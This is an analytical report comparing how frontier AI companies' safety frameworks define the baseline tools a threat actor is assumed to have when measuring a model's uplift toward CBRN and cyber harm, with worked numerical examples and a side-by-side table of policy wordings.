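# Baselines for AI uplift: what threat actors are assumed to have already

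## What does it mean to measure uplift against a baseline?

Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models test them before release to see how much they could help someone planning mass harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or on a power grid. A chatbot that explains how a disease spreads gives a would-be attacker almost no help if any public library has the same explanation. The threat actor is the person or group that researchers imagine misusing the model. The baseline is the tools and resources researchers assume that actor has without the model. Uplift is how much adding the model to the baseline improves the actor's performance or chance of success.

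### Why thresholds ask what a model adds

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy that sets out the safeguards required if its models have certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. The frameworks usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own against human intentions.

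Each framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which it requires stronger safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must add protections, such as stricter blocking of dangerous requests or better security for the model's files, before going further. According to the summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the thresholds for weapons largely concern people without expertise. The criteria are whether the model's instruction would let them reliably make and use a weapon, and whether the resulting uplift is "material".

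A threshold could instead be based on how dangerous a model's answers are, without any comparison, but textbooks and search engines would fail that test too. The Frontier Model Forum therefore lists added risk first among the features that make a danger suitable for a framework, meaning that the model must do more than replace an equally effective tool. Safeguards can also hinder drug discovery, because the biological knowledge that speeds it up is closely related to the knowledge that lowers barriers to a weapon. A rule without a comparison would hinder that research even where withholding the model made no difference to the attacker.

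### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Fix one actor and one task. Let *p*₀ be the actor's chance of success with the baseline alone, and *p*₁ the chance with the baseline plus the model. Uplift then has two common forms:

- as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀
- as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀

In an invented example, an actor succeeds 5% of the time with the baseline and 8% of the time with a model added. The difference is 3 percentage points and the ratio is 1.6. One could also report the ratio as a 60% increase, which sounds much more alarming than 3 percentage points.

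*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart-attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark-attack deaths. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio. They divide people's performance with the AI by people's performance without it, so 1.0 means no gain and 5.0 means five times the performance. They argue that because a ratio has no units, it can be used to compare results from a test scored in percent with results from one scored in items per minute. They give 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher, and the invented actor's ratio of 1.6 is well below that.

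The ratio breaks down when the unaided actor has no chance of success, because the formula then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable, and they want it to receive the highest level of scrutiny. That is a sensible warning, but it is the same whether the actor's new chance is one in two or one in ten thousand, so the difference between the aided and unaided chances is still needed. Experiments also don't measure either chance directly. Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so researchers score them on harmless stand-in tasks, and a doubled score on a stand-in task need not mean a doubled chance of causing harm.

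Frameworks seldom say how much uplift is enough to cross a threshold. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company proposes to measure "material uplift" by comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not, but gives no figure for "material". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* interprets the word as statistically significant and of meaningful size. That still doesn't specify how large the uplift must be, so an increase from 5% to 8% might or might not cross the threshold.

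Organizations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to real-world harm by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

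### Marginal risk and absolute risk

A model may add harm by leading more people to attempt attacks, as well as by making each attacker more likely to succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, therefore counts additional attempts separately from gains in the success rate. Suppose 100 copies of the invented actor each make one attempt, and the model raises their success rate from 5% to 8%, so they succeed 8 times instead of 5. Suppose the model also draws in 100 beginners who would never have tried, and 1% of them succeed. Total successes rise to 9, but the average success rate across all 200 people falls from 5% to 4.5%. Anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the model had made attackers worse. The paper assumes a similar pattern for the hardest intrusions, where AI attracts less skilled newcomers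 and most of them fail.

Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources (here, 9 successes). Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline (here, 4 successes). Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain why companies lean towards marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but a comparison can be informative even when both risks being compared are uncertain.

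*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into parameters and estimates each one for a world in which the attacker uses no language model, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. It then estimates how much risk language models add. This method suits misuse by people but fits poorly where the feared harm is an AI system escaping human control, because there is no earlier level of that harm to use as a baseline.

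Uplift over a baseline does not show whether the total number of successes is acceptable. If the baseline had produced 90 successes instead of 5, an extra 4 would look small, even though nobody should accept a total of 94.

### What a baseline has to specify

The 5% in the example is meaningless unless we know which actor and conditions it applies to. A complete baseline specifies the actor, the tools, the date, the time and money allowed, and whether the tools include AI models.

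Uplift depends on the skill and resources an actor already has. A state laboratory may gain nothing from a model that would greatly help a novice. Uplift also depends on which tools the comparison group can use. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that people working without AI keep web search, documentation and whatever else they would normally have. Taking these away would lower their score and inflate the uplift. Studies of weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet search, but according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some make that comparison only implicitly.

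The description of a baseline needs to include the date of each tool, because a search engine in 2026 is a different product from one in 2021. It also needs to include participants' time and budget. A model that mainly saves effort will show a large uplift if participants have one afternoon, and perhaps none if they have a year and can pay for help, so two honest studies of the same model could disagree for this reason alone.

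Whether the baseline includes current AI causes the most trouble. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many thresholds refer to increasing what humans can do, or to automating expert work, without specifying whether the humans in the comparison already use AI. If the baseline does include current AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether it covers the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. Williams and colleagues list several reference points, including human performance on a task, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model.

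Four terms help to keep these choices apart.

| Term | What it means |
|---|---|
| Pre-AI baseline | Tools without modern AI systems, such as search engines and textbooks |
| Post-AI baseline | Tools that include the AI models already available |
| Dated baseline | The tools of a stated year, which later releases do not change |
| Moving baseline | The tools and models available now, which evaluators update as new ones appear |

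The first two terms describe what a baseline contains, and the last two describe whether its contents change. People often confuse these questions. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives "only having 2023-level technology" as an example of a pre-AI baseline, but the weights of Meta's LLaMA language models, the files needed to run them, leaked online in March 2023. A baseline dated 2023 therefore still needs to specify which AI models it includes, if any. A baseline dated 2025 would include many AI models, but its contents would never change. Differing uses of "marginal risk" add to the confusion. The Frontier Model Forum reserves the term for comparisons with a moving baseline, while Williams and colleagues use it for a comparison with any baseline, as this section does.

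According to the Forum, a baseline fixed at a given date provides a clear, constant benchmark, but it ignores real changes in the threat and could handicap a careful company whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline accounts for those changes, but a series of models can each add a little and together produce a large increase that no single assessment shows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts moving baselines with the practice in mature safety-critical industries, which estimate risk before and after protective measures and judge it against a stable baseline.

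### The six steps of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

Much of this vocabulary came out of a dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and modify. The developer cannot recall a released model or see what people do with it. Critics pointed to the dangerous information the models could produce, and defenders replied that the same information was already on the internet. A policy brief from late 2023, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), proposed judging open models by the risk they add relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. In February 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this proposal into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modelling in computer security. Spear-phishing (fraudulent email tailored to its recipient) illustrates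 the steps well.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, describes how it would happen, and says who would attempt it with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency would go about phishing differently.
2. Establish the existing risk. How much phishing is there already, and how much damage does it do without open models?
3. Establish the existing defences, both technical and legal, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
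4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing risk and defences, the analyst asks what the open model changes. It may only duplicate what people could do before, or it may run into filters that stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. It may also create a danger that the defences cannot handle.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Defences improve, sometimes with the help of the same models.
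6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve or attackers adapt.

Steps two to four correspond roughly to *p*₀ and *p*₁. The formula leaves out the fifth step because it treats the actor's chance of success as depending only on the actor and the tools, but that chance also depends on what defenders do next. Kapoor and colleagues let analysts compare an open release with the status quo, or with a hypothetical release through a company's own servers if the analysts also examine how well that company's safeguards hold up.

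They then checked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse against the steps. Six of the seven were incomplete, and four (on spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological risk) contained no evidence of marginal risk. The cyberattack study identified no clear threat actor, did not report how common malware attacks already were, and made no comparison with closed models or with information on the internet. The disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably the larger expense. The biological study also omitted the existing risk, the ease of defence and the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that these gaps did not make the studies wrong, but meant that they could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk to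 society.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to two cases. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers had long had automated tools for this and defenders could run the same tools first. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged it considerable. Image-editing software had existed for years, but customised open models let non-experts target a particular person, and good defences were hard to find. The judgement about software flaws now looks dated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which considers cyberattacks more broadly, assumes that a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raises the success rate of lower-tier attackers above their baseline.

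The procedure's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the added risk, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has yet thought of. Its central requirement is to compare models with existing tools and proprietary models, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not do this systematically.

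## Which tools do company safety frameworks assume the actor already has?

Companies usually describe the actor's existing tools in a single phrase that is easy to miss. Some put it in the sentence that defines the capability threshold, others put it in an appendix or a footnote, and a few leave it out. Companies also revise the phrase, and they do not always list the revision among their changes. A company that reports no meaningful uplift in two different years may therefore be assuming different existing tools each time.

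### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with "non-AI baselines (e.g. search engines or textbooks)", or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. This is a pre-AI baseline, and it needed no cutoff date because it excluded AI by name. Many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the links, so an evaluator who followed the 2023 wording today would have to switch that feature off.

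Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the definition with a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. An appendix, rather than the policy's main table, compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

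The appendix is unusually complete for these documents, since it specifies the actor, the time, the money and the date, but it leaves unclear whether "online resources" include chatbots or only web pages. ChatGPT was online throughout 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. If chatbots count, a new Claude model provides uplift only if it adds something beyond GPT-4. Otherwise, everything that AI contributes is uplift.

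A footnote helps a little in deciding whether the baseline includes chatbots. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and that the policy aims to measure risk relative to the world in 2023 so that the company can understand how much risk the current generations of frontier models are creating. This favours including chatbots, since they existed in 2023, but GPT-4 arguably belongs to the current generations whose risk Anthropic wanted to measure, which is a reason to exclude them.

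Replacing "non-AI baselines" with a dated set of online resources could have been a large change or almost none, depending on how the wording is read. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 describes the eleven changes the company considered most notable, and the new baseline is not among them.

Outsiders had a description of the 2023 baseline but no figure for how much a model could add to it, so they could not work out when a model would cross the threshold. Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific cut-off. It kept a list of CBRN capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

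The burden of proof partly made up for this vagueness. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. An unclear baseline makes this harder to show and so pushes the company towards more protection. Something like this happened in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company later described its general practice in uncertain cases as precautionary, meaning that it introduced the safeguards without having established that a model had passed the threshold.

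Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a second weapons threshold, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), published two months later, kept both. The threshold for people with basic backgrounds, now called CBRN-3, kept its comparison with 2023-level online resources. The new one, CBRN-4, covers help to moderately resourced state programmes. A model crosses it if it lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic defined this threshold by the team's skills and did not mention what tools it already has. By 2025 such a team would presumably have used AI models for ordinary work, but Anthropic did not specify whether the comparison should include that use.

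Cyberattacks had even less of a baseline. Anthropic listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks as something to investigate, but it set no formal threshold and did not say what the enhancement would be relative to.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and its revisions

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole document as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version kept a threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, but limited it to chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It dropped the appendix of detailed definitions, which had contained the 2023 comparison, the year of time and the assumption of funding. A separate threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to cause damage far beyond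 that of COVID-19. Neither threshold had a tool baseline.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry still imply a comparison. At the threshold for people with basic backgrounds, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing its model. This wording doesn't specify the baseline, which could be a search engine, a 2023 chatbot or last month's open-weight release, and these would give very different answers.

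Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post published the same day, saying that pre-set capability levels had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished.

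None of these reasons concerns the choice of 2023 as a reference year, and the post does not mention that the comparison was removed. Difficulty in measuring uplift precisely would be a weak reason for dropping a precise baseline, and I found no such argument in the post. Better experiments can reduce uncertainty about how much a model helps, but not uncertainty about what to compare it with, which comes from the wording.

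The gap probably matters little for Anthropic's own conduct at present. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company commits to keep at least its ASL-3 protections once it reaches the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. A company that already applies the protections does not need a baseline to decide whether to apply them. The baseline would matter if Anthropic later wanted to argue that a model fell below the threshold, or if another developer adopted the recommendation and had to work out when it applied.

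Four revisions followed in less than five months. The first two, in April, did not change the weapons thresholds. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), version 3.3, effective 26 May, revised the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The July changelog records no further change to that threshold, and the version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has the following test.

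A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. With the model, this team could carry the work from design to deployment, which would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number (for example, hundreds) of world-leading specialists. A footnote defines the baseline for "otherwise" as "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

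The 2026 footnote brings back a dated baseline, but in a different place. The 2024 wording did not mention AI models, while the footnote expressly includes them and sets a 2023 cutoff.

Without the footnote, the release of one capable model could keep later models from reaching the threshold. Suppose a company releases a model in 2027 that can replace the specialists. A team would then no longer need to recruit one, whichever model it used next. An evaluator who took "otherwise" to mean "with everything else available today" would conclude that every later model, however capable, removed no barrier and stayed below the threshold. Fixing the comparison at 2023 prevents this, but the protection is only partial. Anthropic introduces the footnote as an example, and the same threshold describes scarce expertise as "currently" the primary barrier, which might no longer hold once models have made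 the expertise less scarce.

The revision changed more than the baseline. It lowered the damage threshold from far beyond that of COVID-19, in version 3.0, to a level comparable to COVID-19. But it also narrowed the kind of help from the model that counts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment of its models, the blogger thezvi objected that the new version narrows to substitution for scarce human expertise "to the exclusion of other methods". For instance, a model that made an existing specialist ten times faster would be hard to fit under the new wording, although it would have fitted easily under the old one.

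In Anthropic's policy, the threshold for people with basic backgrounds has no footnote and no stated baseline, while the neighbouring row of the same table has a baseline of 2023 AI models. The policy does not commit the company to the 2023 baseline in both rows, though a reader might reasonably guess that Anthropic intends it.

Anthropic also sets a baseline for AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, a danger that involves no outside attacker. Version 2.2 used the average pace of progress from early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic roughly estimated as a 35-fold yearly increase in effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. At that pace, two years of progress in one year would be an increase of 35², or about a thousandfold. Anthropic now compares progress with the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over an extended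 period, both "in the absence of significant AI contributions." To meet the threshold, progress must be double both rates.

A hypothetical case shows why the two baselines matter. Suppose that progress never exceeded a ninefold scale-up per year before AI contributed much, and that without AI tools it would now have slowed to threefold. AI tools keep it at ninefold, which would otherwise take two years, so AI has doubled the pace relative to a world without it. A pure uplift measure would therefore count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic's threshold remains uncrossed because the pace only matches the historical best, and doubling that would require an 81-fold scale-up in a year. Anthropic confirms in its July changelog that it intends this result. If progress is constant or slowing, a large contribution from AI does not count as crossing, because the company wants the threshold to capture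 the onset of a dramatic acceleration.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI initially set no date for the tools it compared its models with. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 graded each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in several categories. In the CBRN category, a model was low risk if its information was about as useful as existing resources, such as the internet. A model moved up if it provided "meaningfully improved assistance" to experts, and further up if it did so for people with only basic training. The assistance presumably had to improve on those same existing resources.

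The second version, from April 2025, dropped the low and medium tiers and tied the baseline to a specific year. In the biological and chemical category, a model now reaches the high level if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual assistance (help they could not otherwise have had) relative to unlimited access to a baseline of "tools available in 2021". That year precedes the public release of ChatGPT, so the baseline contains very little of what most people now call AI, even though OpenAI does not exclude AI by name. Because access is unlimited, an evaluator cannot inflate the uplift by restricting the comparison group's use of those tools.

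OpenAI again names specific tools in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The lowest CBRN tier compares the model with public information or search engines, similar to the 2023 beta's comparison with the internet.

The effect of the comparison depends on where a company places it. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes it in the threshold that triggers safeguards, so the choice of 2021 as the baseline directly affects whether OpenAI has to act. In a lowest tier, the comparison only identifies models that add nothing of concern, meaning those no better than a search engine. It doesn't alone establish how far above a search engine the next tier begins, or whether evaluators should keep using the search engine as the baseline for higher tiers.

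"Public information" is also ambiguous. An open-weight model is public, though most people would hesitate to call it information, so an evaluator who wanted a low uplift figure would have some room to argue that it belongs in the baseline.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) includes the comparison in its threshold. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if its interactive instruction gives "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or existing tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon uses the same comparison for cyberattacks, with a moderately skilled actor in place of the non-expert, and gives internet search as an example of an existing tool. "Existing" could refer to the tools available in February 2025, when Amazon published the framework, or to those available when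 it tests a model. On the second reading, the baseline changes every time a competitor releases something better, and the phrase doesn't exclude open-weight models.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which shares a title with OpenAI's later document, resolves that ambiguity by comparing a model with currently available tools, explicitly including open-weight models. The baseline therefore includes existing AI models and changes as new tools become available. Of the companies' phrases, only Microsoft's assumes that the threat actor has already downloaded a capable model.

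Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) does not name any tools the actor is assumed to have. A model reaches the most serious tier if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. This means no alternative could enable the scenario, so the baseline would seem to include earlier AI models as well as search engines.

The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included a threshold for models that significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats and so increase that person's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". That phrase was imprecise, but it at least directed evaluators to look at alternatives. The third edition, from September 2025, drops the phrase and defines its CBRN threshold as uplift to actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm at a severe scale.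 "Uplift" and "additional" both imply a comparison, but the threshold does not specify what the actors had before.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a limit of a different type. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a system is acceptable for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. An evaluator can check this without any comparison group, which makes it much cheaper to test than uplift. But the figure measures how reliably the safeguards refuse and not what the model could contribute if they failed. A weak model and a very capable one could both pass with the same refusal rate.

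### The phrases side by side

Entries in quotation marks are the companies' own words, and the rest are paraphrases. "Unmentioned" means the phrase alone does not make clear whether the actor has AI models.

| Company | Document and date | Baseline wording | AI models in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, September 2023 | "non-AI baselines (e.g. search engines or textbooks)" | Excluded |
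| Anthropic | Versions 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | "2023-level online resources" | Unmentioned |
| Anthropic | Version 3.0, February 2026, both weapons thresholds | None | Unmentioned |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026, non-novel weapons | None | Unmentioned |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026, novel weapons | "the best AI models as of 2023" | Included, up to 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | Existing resources, such as the internet | Unmentioned |
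| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | "tools available in 2021" | Unmentioned, but the date keeps out ChatGPT and its successors |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026, lowest CBRN tier | Public information or search engines | Unmentioned |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Unmentioned |
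| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | Included |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | "uniquely enable" | Unmentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | "compared to other means" | Unmentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, third edition, September 2025 | Additional expected harm, with no tools named | Unmentioned |
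| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | None (a limit on answers to restricted queries) | Not applicable |

Only one phrase excludes AI models outright, and Anthropic stopped using it in 2024. Two phrases include them, but Microsoft counts all those available now, while Anthropic counts only those available up to 2023. For most of the other phrases, the evaluator has to decide whether AI models count.

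### Four groups of baseline

Some frameworks assume the actor has specific non-AI tools. The first version of Anthropic's framework does this, and so do the beta of OpenAI's framework and the lowest tier of its 2026 version, provided that evaluators read "internet" and "search engines" in the ordinary sense. These baselines are easy to understand and to reproduce with volunteers, who need only a browser and a library. Only Anthropic's wording includes "non-AI", so only it excludes search engines that generate answers with AI.

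Some frameworks assume the actor has **the tools available in a stated year**. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is the clearest example. Anthropic's 2023 baselines are also of this kind, although one includes AI models and the other may or may not. Evaluators have to work out what an attacker would have had in the stated year, and as time passes it gets harder to give a volunteer those tools and nothing newer.

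Amazon's "existing tools" and Google DeepMind's former "other means" leave open which tools count and as of what date. Meta's test is similar, because whether a model is unique depends on the alternatives, which Meta does not list. A company that cannot predict what will be available in two years may have good reason to leave room for judgement. But the company then makes that judgement itself, usually after it has built the model and has a commercial reason to release it.

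Only Microsoft's framework counts open-weight models among the tools the actor already has. Its wording comes closest to describing what a real attacker could use on the day of the test, and an evaluator can apply it without guessing what attackers had in the past. This baseline also produces the smallest uplift figures, and they shrink as open-weight models improve.

Anthropic's current threshold for people with basic backgrounds, Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold and xAI's limit specify no baseline, so they fall outside all four groups. Anthropic and Google DeepMind need one because their thresholds depend on the words "significantly help" and "uplift", whereas xAI measures a quantity that doesn't require one.

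### One model under several wordings

Suppose that a company tests a new model on people with a basic science education, using a harmless stand-in for part of a weapons task. With the model, 40% of them succeed. The company also knows how similar people do without it:

- With search engines and textbooks but no AI, 10% succeed, and the tools of 2021 give the same result.
- With the best AI models of 2023 added, 16% succeed.
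- With today's best open-weight model added, 37% succeed.

The companies' documents contain no agreed figure for meaningful uplift, so let the evaluator settle on 10 percentage points.

| Wording | Success without the new model | Uplift | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines or textbooks, non-AI | 10% | 30 points | Yes |
| Tools available in 2021 | 10% | 30 points | Yes |
| 2023-level online resources | 10% or 16% | 30 or 24 points | Yes, on either reading |
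| Existing tools | 10% to 37% | 3 to 30 points | Depends on the evaluator |
| Current tools, including open-weight models | 37% | 3 points | No |

The model, the people and their performance with the model are the same in every row. A company would have to add safeguards under the 2021 wording but could release the same model unchanged under the last wording. In either case, it could truthfully report that it had measured uplift against a baseline.

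Meta's test gives a less definite result. If 37% success is enough to make the catastrophic scenario feasible, an attacker could already carry it out with the open-weight model, so the new model does not *uniquely* enable it. If the scenario requires something that only the last 3 points provide, the new model might. xAI's limit does not depend on the 40%, so the model would be acceptable as long as it refused often enough.

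The row for 2023-level online resources looks safe only because the new model is so strong. If a weaker model brought success to 22%, the uplift would be 12 points against web pages and textbooks, which is over the line, but 6 points against the best AI models of 2023, which is under it. The decision would then depend entirely on whether Anthropic's "online resources" included a chatbot, which the 2024 and 2025 versions of its framework left unsettled.

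## Why does OpenAI compare with the tools of 2021?

OpenAI's baseline year of 2021 is the earliest in any company threshold for biological and chemical weapons that specifies a year. Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated a series of models as having crossed this threshold. It did not explain why it chose 2021, either beside the threshold or in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from the threshold's wording and the date's practical effect.

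### The wording of the High threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The framework measures this assistance relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Fortune (2025), by contrast, described the risk as extending to people with no scientific background.

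"Counterfactual" excludes whatever the novice would have found with the 2021 tools anyway. "Meaningful" implies a minimum size, though OpenAI gives no figure. "Enables" seems more demanding still, because a model that only saved a capable novice a few weeks would not enable anything new. But OpenAI describes the associated harm as a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks, and saving time could well produce that. An evaluator might therefore place a model below the threshold based on the word "enables" but above it based on the description of the harm.

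Fixing the tools at 2021 excludes ChatGPT and everything after it, which lowers the novice's chance of success without the model and makes the threshold easier to cross. Unlimited access raises that chance, because the imagined novice gets everything the 2021 tools can offer, and so makes the threshold harder to cross. OpenAI doesn't specify the novice's time or money, so its wording covers someone with one free weekend as well as someone with five years to spare. Anthropic's 2024 definition gave the attacker funding and up to a year.

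OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology and chemistry doesn't specify a baseline year. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by completing the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. The word "novel" partly serves as a baseline, because it excludes threats people have already made with older tools.

### The "net new" criterion

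OpenAI also uses 2021 at an earlier stage, when it decides which dangers to track before setting any threshold. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It is net new if nobody can currently bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources but without frontier AI. OpenAI adds "e.g., available as of 2021" to explain what it means by existing tools. The scale, the cost and the actor responsible all count as part of the outcome. A novice building a biological weapon would therefore be net new, but a state doing so would not, because state laboratories built them long before AI.

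OpenAI excludes frontier AI by name in this criterion, but only implies the exclusion through the date in the High threshold. Together, the two passages suggest that "2021" is shorthand for the world before frontier AI. They don't fit together perfectly, because the threshold fixes the year, while the criterion gives it only as an example and uses the words "currently" and "existing", which point to the present.

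Suppose that by 2031 cheap kits and better manuals, with no AI involved, let a novice do what only a specialist could do in 2021. On a natural reading, the danger would no longer be net new, and OpenAI, which reviews its categories periodically, could stop tracking it. But a model that repeated the manuals could still cross the High threshold, because its help would be large relative to 2021. Whether OpenAI kept its safeguards would depend on which it gave priority, the net new criterion or the High threshold.

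### A 2024 baseline for AI research, and none for cyberattacks

For AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline instead. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. It reaches Critical if it is a research agent better than human scientists, or if it brings about a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts several months. OpenAI's example is a speed-up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

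OpenAI's researchers already had ChatGPT and coding assistants in 2024, so this baseline is tied to a past year but includes AI. It is easier to document than the 2021 baseline because it describes one company's staff and output. However, a researcher who joined in 2026 has no 2024 baseline at OpenAI. The self-improvement threshold has also proved harder to reach than the cybersecurity and biology thresholds. OpenAI treated the August 2026 versions of its models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both cybersecurity and biology but judged that neither reached High in self-improvement.

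The cybersecurity thresholds don't specify a baseline year. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's examples are automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and use of relevant software flaws. "Existing" could refer to April 2025, when OpenAI published the wording, or to the day of the test. On the second reading, a model would get no credit for removing a bottleneck that an earlier model had already removed.

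The ambiguity has not stopped OpenAI from applying the thresholds, probably because an evaluator can check whether a model automates an attack without deciding what attackers had before. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, brings back the comparison with what people could do before. Its corresponding cyber tier describes "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", but still doesn't specify a baseline year.

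### Possible reasons for the different years

In its table of thresholds, OpenAI does not explain why biology and AI research have different baseline years and cyberattacks have none, so any explanation is an inference from the wording.

The simplest explanation is that 2021 was the last full year before ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. With a fixed date, evaluators also don't have to decide whether each modern product counts as AI, a decision that Anthropic's early phrase "non-AI baselines" left to them.

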